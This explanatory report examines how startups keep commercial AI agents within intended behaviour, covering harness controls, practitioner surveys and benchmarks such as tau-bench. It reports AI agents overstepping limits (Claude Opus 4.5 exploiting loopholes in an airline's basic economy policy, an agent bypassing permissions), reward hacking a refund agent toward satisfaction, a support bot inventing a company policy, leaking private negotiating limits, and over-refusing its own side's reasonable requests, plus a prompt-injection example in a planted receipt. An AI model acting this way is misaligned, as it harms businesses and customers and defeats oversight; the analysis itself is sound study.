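# Keeping commercial AI agents within intended behaviour: what startups try and where it falls short

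## What it means for a commercial agent to behave as intended

A commercial AI agent is a software product in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps, using tools such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. Businesses buy agents to answer customers, write code and deal with suppliers. The seller is often a startup that usually rents its model from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The startup then has to get a model it did not train to behave as intended, which means acting in ways that the startup, its customers and its users would endorse, and staying within limits that nobody thought to write down.

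An ordinary program follows the branches a programmer wrote. An agent has more freedom, which is the reason to buy one. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends agents for work that has resisted fixed rules, such as approving refunds, where decisions depend heavily on exceptions and context.

Suppose a homeware shop buys a refund agent from a startup. The shop gives refunds within 30 days, except on final-sale goods, and refund requests above $100 go to a member of staff. A customer writes that her $60 kettle arrived cracked.

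### The agent loop

The model cannot send her the money. It takes in text and produces text, and the rest is the work of the harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and checks. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A refund agent would run in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the company that built the product), the shop's refund policy, a description of each tool, and the customer's message.
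2. From this the model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it requests the order record.
3. The harness looks up the order and adds the result to the prompt: one kettle, $60, delivered 12 days ago, not a final-sale item.
4. The harness sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model, which requests a $60 refund. The harness can compare the request with the $100 limit before it passes the request to the payment system. It then adds the confirmation to the prompt.
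5. The harness queries the model again. This time the output contains no tool call, only a message telling the customer that her money is on its way, and the turn ends.

In this loop, the shop's policy and the customer's complaint both reach the model as text in one prompt. Labels mark which parts should carry more weight, but they work only if the model follows them. The prompt also keeps growing, and every model has a maximum length it can process. When a Codex conversation gets too long, Bolin explains, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. If a refund dispute lasts for days, a condition could be lost when the conversation is shortened.

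### Whose intentions count

The kettle case involves more parties than the shop and its customer. The model developer has trained the model to be honest and to refuse certain requests. The startup wants one product it can sell to many shops. The shop, as the business customer, sets the agent's rules and wants to keep its buyers happy without giving money away. The user wants her $60, and might still want it on day 34. The kettle's manufacturer has no say in the agent's instructions, but the agent will contact it if the shop tries to recover the cost. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats conflicts between such parties as only partly technical, since someone has to decide whose interests come first.

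When a shop and a user want different things from an agent, the shop's wishes mostly prevail, but only within the law. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that under Australian Consumer Law a bot can mislead customers by denying a remedy they are entitled to or by promising too much. From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect people talking to software with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An agent could follow a business's instructions exactly and still cause that business to break either law.

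Some conflicts of interest are harder for the user to notice. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai draw on the law governing human representatives, who owe loyalty to the person they act for. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the platform running the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within his budget but never learns that a cheaper one was available. In a variant, the agent chooses the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, which matches values the model developer trained in.

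Whether an instruction is acceptable depends largely on whom the agent represents. If a shop tells its refund agent to offer store credit before cash, that may be ordinary salesmanship, where the law allows it. Hiding the same instruction in an agent that shoppers believe works for them would betray their trust.

Dealing with the manufacturer raises a different difficulty. Suppose the shop tells the agent to ask for $40 back on the kettle, accept $25 if it must, and keep the lower figure private. The manufacturer's representative then asks for the lowest acceptable amount. A model that tends to help whoever is talking to it may simply answer. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests agents in this situation, and counts it as a failure when the agent leaks a private fact, gives way under pressure or hints that its side is desperate. Refusing its own side's reasonable requests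 also counts as a failure, since otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles bill disputes and complaints by phone, so the complaint about the kettle may soon come from an agent too.

### Four ways to go wrong, and plain inability

An agent can fail its business customer because its rules were incomplete, it broke a clear rule, an outsider redirected it, or it pursued a metric instead of the goal that metric was meant to track. It helps to distinguish these failures because their remedies differ.

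When rules are incomplete, an agent can follow each one and still defeat the policy's purpose. For example, a shop might bar refunds on final-sale goods but permit exchanges. If a customer wants money back for a final-sale lamp, the agent could exchange it for a full-price lamp and then refund that one. Anthropic reports nearly the same thing in the system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5, which it tested as a simulated airline's service agent. The airline's policy barred changes to basic economy bookings. The model cancelled the booking and made a new one, or upgraded the cabin, changed the flight and in some cases downgraded again. Anthropic thought the behaviour looked like empathy, since the model's written reasoning focused on customers' distress, such as a death in the family. The behaviour stopped when the model was told explicitly that the policy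 was meant to block every route to a change. This suggests that a business can fix such problems by changing the policy's wording, though somebody had to discover the loopholes first.

People also leave gaps in their instructions to human representatives. Riedl and Desai explain that the law fills these gaps with implied authority, which lets a representative do what he reasonably understands the task to require. A representative who goes further is liable, but a language model cannot be fined.

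When an agent breaks a clear rule, a shop needs a control outside the model, because better wording does not help. For example, the prompt might limit refunds to $100, yet the agent refunds a customer $240 for a set of plates. A payment tool that rejects refunds above the limit would block this one.

An agent can appear obedient when an outsider has redirected it. For example, a customer might upload a "receipt" containing a line that tells the model to send a large refund to a different card. If the model complies, this is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in material the agent reads as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. A customer can also type such an order directly into the chat. She is entitled to ask for a refund but has no authority to rewrite the policy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate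 authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes designing agents that are corrigible and also resist misuse as an unsolved problem.

*Preventing agentic AI drift* (Amla, 2026) recounts the best-known story of an agent pursuing a measure instead of the goal. A customer talked a service agent into a refund against company policy and then left a glowing public review. The agent began granting refunds more freely, optimising for customer satisfaction at the company's expense. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

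The story calls for some caution because Amla is an executive at Kyndryl's consulting arm, which sells advice on the subject. DigitalToday, summarising a CNBC report, attributes what seems to be the same case to Suja Viswesan of IBM, and its version mentions no reviews, only that the agent ignored the refund policy. Without the reviews, the agent simply broke a rule. A review can change an agent's behaviour only if it reaches the model through the prompt, a stored memory or further training, and anyone trying to fix such an agent would first have to find out which.

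Sometimes the agent cannot do the job. It miscounts the days since delivery, it cannot open the photograph of the crack, or the order system is down. *AgentRx* (2026) offers a checklist for using a record of the agent's steps to tell such cases apart. The checklist includes whether the agent misunderstood what the user wanted, lacked information or a tool it needed, or ran into an outage.

It is often unclear why an agent failed to behave as intended. Suppose it refunds a purchase on day 34, which seems to be past the deadline. It may have miscounted the days, counted from a later date because the policy never fixed the starting point, or known the refund was late and paid it anyway. The payment record is the same in all three cases. A full transcript helps, but it has to be interpreted, and when there are thousands of them, another model usually does this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*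 (2026) uses a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures into problems of tool use, logic and alignment. It classes invented information as an alignment problem, although a model could also make up an order number because it cannot tell what it knows from what it has guessed.

Even the people who write tests for agents sometimes get the intended answer wrong. τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes 50 tasks for an airline. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of them. The others had faults such as ambiguous instructions or answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, for instance because they required the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbade it.

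Anthropic described the basic economy workaround in two ways. The system card describes it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents it as an example of a model's capabilities outpacing the benchmarks, and in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, the company calls it only "technically" a failure, because nobody had anticipated that way of helping. An airline that earns money from the restriction would presumably prefer the system card's description.

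### Two senses of "alignment"

Companies that sell agents and researchers who study AI safety mean somewhat different things by "alignment". In product writing, an agent is aligned when it does what the business wants. OpenAI's guide to building agents includes checks that keep responses consistent with "brand values", and OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes guardrails (checks outside the main model that can block or change what goes in or out) as keeping decisions "aligned with human intent, policy, and ethics". Alignment in this sense is a property of the whole product. If the payment tool rejects any refund above $100, the refund agent stays within that limit even when the model requests a larger one.

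Alignment researchers more often ask whether the model itself is trying to do what its designers or operators want. Confining a model with other aims to a secure environment does not make it aligned. They also ask what the model would do if nobody were observing it, or if it were far more capable than the people checking its work. A refund agent with a spending cap and a complete log could pass every test the shop cares about, and these questions would still be unanswered.

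These may well be one problem at different scales. Casper argues in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term* that making present-day systems go well would produce tools and laws that carry over to higher stakes. One of his examples is recommender systems, which force engineers to separate what people want from what they seem to want. The refund agent that chased good reviews failed to make that distinction. The causes can overlap too. Li and Shi trace both sycophancy and the agent's caving in to a supplier to a tendency to defer to the current speaker, which models pick up when developers train them on human ratings.

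The case for treating commercial agents and very capable systems as different problems rests largely on what happens after a failure. A shop whose agent issues a bad refund can find it in the accounts, try to get the money back and rewrite the policy. Riedl and Desai expect chargebacks and existing checks on online payments to contain many of the mistakes agents make. These remedies work because the mistakes are visible and mostly reversible. A very capable system that behaved well only while people were checking would give no such visible warning.

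Whether a refund agent should be generous or strict is a business decision, but making it reliably follow that decision is a technical problem. Casper was replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that if companies present bland, inoffensive products as successes of alignment, people who dislike those products will turn against the research. Casper shares that worry, so they disagree less than it first appears. Some commercial fixes seem to contribute more to the research question than others. A cap on the payment tool protects the shop but teaches researchers very little about the model, whereas they do learn something about it by finding out why it exploits loopholes.

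### What a startup can change

Most of what a startup controls is in the harness. The startup can reword the prompt, as Anthropic did with the airline policy. It can redesign the tools, so that the refund tool takes an order number and looks up the price itself, and the model doesn't choose the amount. It can also limit access by following the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The refund agent would then see only this customer's orders.

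The startup can also set rules for the workflow. For instance, OpenAI recommends sending a case to a person after several failed attempts or before a large refund. The startup can add checks too, but in OpenAI's toolkit these run alongside the agent by default, so a startup that moves money has to make sure the payment waits for the result. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) applies only to Codex's own command-line tool, and that outside tools have to enforce their own limits.

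Changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, is less common. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied deployed agents during 2025 and found that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without tuning weights. Teams used a closed model in 17 of the 20 cases studied in depth. Startups normally cannot control the original training or whatever dispositions it left in the model.

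A prompt can correct only some of a model's failures. Li and Shi ran 13 models through their test of loyalty under pressure. Nine failed in at most 19.5% of trials, three failed in at least 53.6%, and one fell in between. The three worst mostly failed by refusing reasonable requests from their own side, and they did so even when the prompt had no instructions about loyalty. Li and Shi then wrote a system prompt of seven rules based on more than 50 failures, but it did not lower those three models' failure rates to the level of the others. A startup that had built its refund agent on one of the three would probably do better to switch models than to keep rewriting the prompt.

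## How teams keep agents reliable: evidence from interviews and surveys

Companies seldom publish how they keep their agents under control, so outsiders mostly have to ask the people who build them. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues, a group from three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and ran an online survey. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in pilots with real users. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the group based its main results on the 86 that described an agent in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip most questions, so each survey figure is based on fewer than 86 answers, and sometimes only about 30.

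### Short runs on fixed paths

Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent could take before it needed input from a user, 68% said at most ten and 47% said at most four. Limits were looser across a wider set of 89 answers that also covered prototypes and research systems.

The question was about input from the agent's user, who may be a customer with no authority over the agent, so these figures don't measure supervision. The refund agent in the kettle case looked up an order, requested a payment and wrote a reply, then waited for the customer's next message. It would count among the agents limited to four steps, although nobody at the shop had looked at the refund.

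In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers constrained what the agent could do between messages by setting the sequence of tasks in advance, leaving the model to decide only how to do each one. One of these agents helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It cannot change the order of these tasks or set itself a new goal. The nurses who use it know enough to interpret its output, and they make the final decision.

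Such an agent can take minutes to handle a request, which is far too slow for a phone call. But teams told Pan and colleagues that this was about ten times faster than giving the work to a busy colleague. Of 53 survey respondents, 66% allowed their agent minutes or longer to respond. When a response can wait, someone also has time to check it.

Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It works in a sandbox where software tests every change before it goes live, a quicker and stricter check than most other jobs allow.

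Teams also preferred parts they could inspect and change themselves. Seventeen of the 20 had written their own harness, in some cases because company security rules barred outside libraries. Most did not fine-tune the model, partly because they would have to repeat the tuning when the developer replaced the original. About half of the 33 survey respondents kept the system prompt under 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 12% had prompts of more than 10,000. Prompts tend to grow this long as teams add policies and exceptions, often for agents that deal with outside clients.

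### Who checks the output

People do much of the checking. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% used some form of human evaluation, 52% used models to check outputs and 42% used fixed rules. The study's summary describes the 74% as depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods and did not say which they relied on most. Human evaluation included experts reviewing answers, testers trying to break the agent, and users checking that a cited source supports a claim.

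Formal tests were less common. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no benchmark set, which is a collection of tasks with known right answers that can be rerun after every change. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live product and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Without a benchmark set, a team that rewords a prompt to fix how its agent handles one kind of refund may learn from customers that the change caused errors with another kind.

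Some teams use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, to decide which outputs a person needs to see. In the insurance case, the judge scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores, since otherwise nobody would notice when the judge was confident but wrong.

Suppose an agent of this kind produces 1,000 responses a day. The judge gives 200 of them low scores, and experts check all 200. The experts also check 40 of the 800 that scored high and find mistakes in two. That is 5% of the sample, which suggests that about 40 of the 800 contain mistakes. But the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 135. The team would have to pool many days of samples to get a reliable estimate of how many mistakes there are among the responses the judge scored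 high.

All the interviewed teams that used model judges paired them with human review. Evaluation was even less automated in an earlier set of interviews, held between February and May 2025 and reported in *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026). The 19 participants built products on language models, not all of which were agents, and six worked at organisations with no more than 50 staff. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by feel, and 15 worked with experts in the relevant field. Only three used model judges. One participant who had rejected them objected that nobody could trace how the judge reached its verdict.

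Vibe checks can be methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran similar prompts for many characters, read the results to judge whether they sounded like a real person, and recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The marks were subjective, but they let her compare prompts.

User feedback was the most common source of evidence. Of the 19, 17 collected it, though several doubted the value of a thumbs-up button. A participant who worked on legal research explained that an answer can be wrong in several specific ways, and a thumbs-down does not show which one occurred. Watching people use the product was more informative. In tests of a voice interface for cars, the model sometimes did something only loosely related to the request. Engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the model had done what she wanted. A team that measured only whether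 the model followed the literal request would have counted this as a failure.

### How unreliable agents reach production

Pan and colleagues also asked respondents to rank five groups of challenges. Of the 29 who did, 11 (38%) put "core technical performance" first, far more than chose governance or compliance. But the sample is small, and the category combined reliability with speed, scale and computing resources. The interviews are stronger evidence that reliability is the main difficulty, because teams described in some detail where their agents went wrong.

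Many agents are in production even though teams do not yet seem able to make them reliable. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because teams deploy agents where mistakes do little damage.

Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates faults in online services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. Three teams kept their agents in sandboxes or simulated environments. Another team built its own layer of simplified tools, so the agent never accesses the production system directly. One more team gave its agent the same access rights as its user, but found that the agent could get around these restrictions when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

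So at most 11 of the 20 teams described one of these four technical limits. The rest presumably relied more on fixed workflows, narrow sets of tools and human approval at important steps. These restrictions were tightest for agents that dealt with outside users.

Deploying agents to employees first also helps, because employees can report a bad answer before it reaches a customer. Several interviewed teams had launched internally first for this reason, and 52% of 67 survey respondents said their agents mainly served their organisation's employees. But internal use cannot fully explain how teams keep agents reliable, because 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served users at other businesses.

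Like the cap on refunds, these measures protect the product without changing the model. If the agent that investigates faults misreads an outage, read-only access gives an engineer a chance to notice, so the protection depends on how carefully the engineer checks. The company also saves less than it hoped, because it still has to pay someone to carry out each repair.

### What teams still find difficult

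Testing was a common problem. At least seven of the interviewed teams could not test for every situation their agents might face, and relied on expert review while they built suitable tests from scratch. Building tests for the insurance agent took months of collecting and labelling data, because public examples are scarce in a regulated field. Agents made more errors on harder tasks, particularly when they had to combine different kinds of data, and teams often responded by adding human checks.

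The insurance team also has to wait to find out whether the agent was right. While a coding agent's mistake may show up within minutes, when the program fails to run, a mistake in an insurance request may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. By then the agent could have repeated it many times.

Testing is harder still for a startup with many business customers, because those customers differ. One interviewed company automates communication for clients that each have their own tools and local way of speaking. It could not use one standard test for all of them, so it relied on A/B tests and clients' feedback. A startup selling refund agents would have the same difficulty if one shop counted its 30-day refund window from delivery and another from purchase.

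At least five teams had to fit their agents into old systems with their own security and compliance requirements, so they cut features or narrowed the agent's job.

Teams that have test results may still not know what to do with them, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the "results-actionability gap". A team learns that answers are poor but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the prompt, the model or the search that supplies the model with documents. One participant dealt with this by turning each outcome he wanted to prevent into a requirement. He tied every test to particular requirements, so a failed test showed which one the product had broken. For a refund agent, separate tests for late refunds, wrong amounts and payments to the wrong card would be much more useful than a single overall quality score.

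Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put correctness ahead of security. They tended to assume that read-only access and similar restrictions would take care of security, even though 69% of those who answered a survey question about data said their agents retrieve confidential material. The insurance team protects medical records partly through a contract that bars the model provider from training on them, but the contract doesn't stop the agent from showing a record to the wrong person.

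Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* orders priorities differently, with security and complexity as the top barriers. Docker sells tools for isolating software, so it has a commercial interest in that result. The way the questions were grouped may also matter, because the survey by Pan and colleagues put security in the same category as testing and old systems, so nobody could rank it first on its own.

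### How far to trust the numbers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what builders say about their own products. Pan and colleagues did not inspect the agents, and an engineer who describes a human check may not know how often people skip it. The researchers found the 20 cases through their professional networks and events for agent developers, and companies could decline to take part. Only five cases came from startups. Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies with business interests in AI also supported the research with gifts.

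The percentages would be rough even without those problems. If the 31 people who answered the question on evaluation had been a random sample of all teams, the 74% figure would be compatible with a true share between about 57% and 86%. Pan and colleagues recommend treating their results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A more serious problem is that the study covers agents that reached production or a pilot. Teams whose agents failed may also have used short runs and fixed workflows, so those choices may not explain success. Prototypes had looser limits, which may mean that teams tighten control before launch, but the prototypes and the deployed agents were different systems, and nobody followed the same agents over time. The best evidence that the limits help is still the teams' own explanations for using them, which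 are plausible.

### Autonomy since 2025

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Much stronger models have since replaced these. Whether companies have loosened their limits in response depends partly on why they set those limits.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, attribute the ten-step pattern to real weaknesses in the models. They work at Surge AI, which builds environments for training and testing agents. In December 2025 they tested models on 150 customer-support tasks for a simulated seller of computer parts, and the best model failed about 40%. Stronger models could mostly use the tools correctly but misunderstood what people meant. To identify herself, one customer wrote that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim". OpenAI's GPT-5 treated this as a request to change the name. Such mistakes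 would give a shop good reason to watch an agent closely.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that models could handle more independence than people were giving them. Its main evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were also growing more willing to leave the agent alone. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had used it for around 750.

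The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a programmer can run tests on an agent's code, while a shop has no comparable test for whether an agent understood a customer. Both companies also have products to sell. Even in Claude Code, the median run length hardly changed, staying at around 45 seconds.

Later data from coding show the same split between ordinary use and a few very long sessions. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied its customers' use of Claude Code in spring 2026 and reported the results in *AI Agent Autonomy*. The median session lasted one minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 94 minutes. People were active for at most 30% of the time in 83% of the longest sessions but only 9% of the shorter ones. But a session's length is a poor guide to how independently the agent worked. One agent ran for more than three hours because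 it was waiting for another process to finish.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions instead of minutes. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The resemblance to the survey's ten-step limit is a coincidence, because that limit was the most an agent was allowed to do, while this figure is an average of what the agent did. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This division of work is similar to the insurance case, where developers fixed the goals and left the agent to work out each task, but it is looser.

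Evidence on agents outside coding is more limited. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents, almost half of them for software engineering, and estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way. A model classified each action separately, so it may have missed reviews that happened later.

At least one large operator still lets its agents act freely only at fixed points in the process. *RecSys Factory* (August 2026) describes a platform on which agents help run recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show each user. An agent can diagnose a problem and propose a change, but a human operator decides whether to make it. The paper estimates that, at the scale of the Chinese technology company Tencent, each new line of business takes three to six person-months of engineering and oversight, plus 40 to 80 hours of review every month. A small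 startup would struggle to provide that much staff time for every customer.

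## Customer-service agents and written company policy

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, began logging people out when they switched between computers. When one user asked customer support why, a bot signing as "Sam" cited a policy that did not exist, replying that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek.

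The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News. Anysphere co-founder Michael Truell wrote that customers could use several machines and that the answer had come from a "front-line AI support bot". His correction took three hours, and some users had already cancelled by then, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. The number of cancellations is unclear, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records only that the episode "reportedly" led to them. A security update had caused the logouts.

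Anysphere apologised, refunded affected users and began labelling support replies written by AI, eWeek reports. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who objected that Cursor had let a machine pose as a person. Labelling addresses that objection, but a labelled bot can still invent a rule. Cursor's support staff have since described a more cautious way of working. *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor* (Fisher and Hudson) reports that staff use Cursor itself to investigate in over 75% of support interactions. Cursor can also draft replies for staff to review and send. The account covers the human team's work, so it does not show whether a bot still answers some customers alone.

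An agent that speaks for a company can do damage just by misstating its policy. Sam didn't change any accounts or spend any money, so read-only access and spending caps, which protect many of the agents in the interviews by Pan and colleagues, would have made no difference.

### From a policy document to a reply

Sierra, Decagon and Intercom sell customer-service agents to other businesses, and each has to make its agents follow those businesses' written rules. Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* describes four layers. In the kettle case, the agent would first retrieve the shop's articles about refunds. Its prompt would contain rules in plain English, such as never comparing the shop's goods with a competitor's by name. Separate models, which Sierra calls supervisors, would check the customer's message and the agent's draft reply, and could block or rewrite the reply. Finally,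 ordinary code would withhold the refund tool until the customer had proved who she was.

Sierra is fairly open about how each layer can fail. Retrieval can bring in instructions planted in an article. The rules sit in the same prompt as the customer's words, so an insistent customer can draw the model's attention away from them. Supervisors are also models and share some of the agent's weaknesses, while fixed code catches only cases that somebody defined in advance. Sierra says each layer catches what the others miss, but this is true only when they fail in different circumstances. If the refund article is out of date, the agent and its supervisor will probably make the same mistake.

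Sierra introduced supervisors for its AI agents in 2024, the same year a tribunal held Air Canada to a fare its chatbot had made up. Sierra's co-founder Clay Bavor conceded at the time that there was "no silver bullet", according to Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI* (2024). In a later version, supervisors audit every action and reply, and Sierra can set them to intercept on risky topics instead of only observing.

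Intercom's agent, Fin, follows a similar sequence. It retrieves relevant articles, applies the business's policies, then answers or passes the question to a person. A last stage checks the answer before the customer sees it. A check that compared each reply with the company's articles would have had a good chance of stopping Sam's reply about the one-device rule, because no article could have contained that rule. Unlike most of the teams in the previous section, Intercom also tunes the model, using data from Fin's live conversations.

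Before launch, these companies test their agents on simulated customers. Sierra's *Simulations* describes using one model to play customers who differ in language, tone and ease with technology, and another to judge whether the agent met the customer's goal and followed procedure. The platform generates test cases from the business's own procedures, articles and past transcripts, and the business can rerun them after every change. Most of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues lacked such tests. Sierra also lets businesses require a person's approval for changes and release them to a fraction of customers first. But tests written from a company's documents are unlikely to reveal what the documents leave out, and Cursor's logouts came from a fault that nobody had yet documented.

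The performance figures come from the vendors. Sierra says its customers run more than 35,000 tests a day and regularly resolve up to 90% of cases. Fin's *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy* reports an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin and a maximum of 93%. The same guide cautions that vendors' inflated claims often reflect deflection, which means keeping customers away from human staff whether or not anyone solved their problem. A user who believed Sam and never wrote back could count as a success on that measure. How vendors define a resolution matters more when they charge for each one.

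### τ-bench and its successors

In 2024 Sierra published τ-bench, a public test of whether agents can follow a company's policy while helping a customer. Each task has a policy document, tools connected to a database, and a customer played by a language model using instructions the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.

A task based on the kettle might tell the simulated customer to ask for a refund, give her order number only if asked, and accept nothing less than the full $60. The correct final state would contain one $60 refund to the original card, and the agent could reach it by any steps and with any wording. The agent would fail if it refunded $50, or if it issued a second refund for a kettle that never broke.

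This makes scoring easy and objective, since nobody has to grade the conversation. The first version had 165 tasks, split between an airline and a shop. In the original 2024 experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, completed fewer than half of them.

τ²-bench followed in 2025 and added a telecoms company. Some steps there are possible only on the customer's own phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through them and check that they worked. Scoring also covers some of what the agent says. The maintainers have since released τ³-bench, which corrects many of the airline tasks.

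### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show a shop how consistently an agent handles the same problem. Pass^k measures this as the probability that the agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. If eight customers arrive with the same cracked kettle, pass^8 is the probability that all eight get the right answer. A different measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the best.

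To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the c successful trials. They then work out what share of all possible groups of k trials contains only successes, and average that share over the tasks:

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three trials out of four, and k is 2. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain two successes, so the estimate is 50%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but that method overestimates on average when there are few trials.

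Agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of attempts. The first has a 10% chance of failing any task, so its chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The second always fails one task in ten and always succeeds at the rest, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage because a shop can find the tasks it always fails and send them to staff, whereas the first agent's errors could occur on any task.

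Real agents fall between these extremes. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, four times on each of 278 tasks from τ²-bench. With four trials per task, the estimate of pass^4 is the share of tasks the agent passed every time. The last column below shows what pass^4 would have been if every task in a domain had the same risk of failure.

| Domain | Average success | pass^4 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally risky |
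|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 17% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 41% |
| Telecoms | 38% | 19% | 2% |

The failures cluster on particular tasks, but the agent also solves many tasks on one attempt and fails them on another. In retail, it succeeded in 80% of attempts but reliably solved only 60% of tasks.

In the airline tests, the agent was better at refusing forbidden requests than at making permitted changes. It refused in all four attempts 75% of the time, but made the permitted change successfully in all four only 19% of the time. Refusing is easier because the agent mostly has to leave the records alone. A company that tested only whether its agent resisted bad requests would therefore overestimate the agent's reliability.

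Scores depend heavily on the model and its settings. On the airline tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a pass^4 of 72% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 48%. OpenAI had already reported an average of 98.7% on the telecoms tasks for the older GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, so the 38% in the table reflects one configuration more than the limits of current models. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

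### Has reliability improved with capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and GAIA, a set of general research tasks. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice where they could, but results still varied from run to run, partly because of tiny rounding differences on busy servers.

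The consistency score is meant to separate reliability from skill, so an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. This gives 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0 if it passes half the time, and only 0.36 if it passes four times out of five.

By this measure, even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Across all their measures, reliability improved slightly over two years. The gains were moderate on customer service but close to nil on GAIA, so the overall result is somewhat too pessimistic for companies that sell refund agents.

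Most models coped well in tests where a tool failed or returned its data in a different format. Rewording the customer's request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", caused more trouble and noticeably lowered the success rate of some models. The most recent models broke rules much less often than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a startup can largely prevent by having the refund tool look up the price itself.

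An agent that succeeded at everything would also be consistent, but gaining the last few percent may take a long time. A busy shop would still see regular mistakes from an agent that scored near 100%. If an agent succeeds in 99% of attempts and every attempt carries the same risk, it has about an 8% chance of failing at least one of eight customers and about a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100.

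### The right result by the wrong steps

The τ-bench paper acknowledges that scoring an agent by the final database can miss a skipped step. If an agent processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it, the records look the same as if it had asked.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 120 tasks for banks, insurers, health services and other regulated businesses. It scored the outcome and the process separately. In one task, a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment. If the bank requires the customer to confirm the dispute in writing, American rules oblige it to say so during the call and give an address. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one of them gave this notice.

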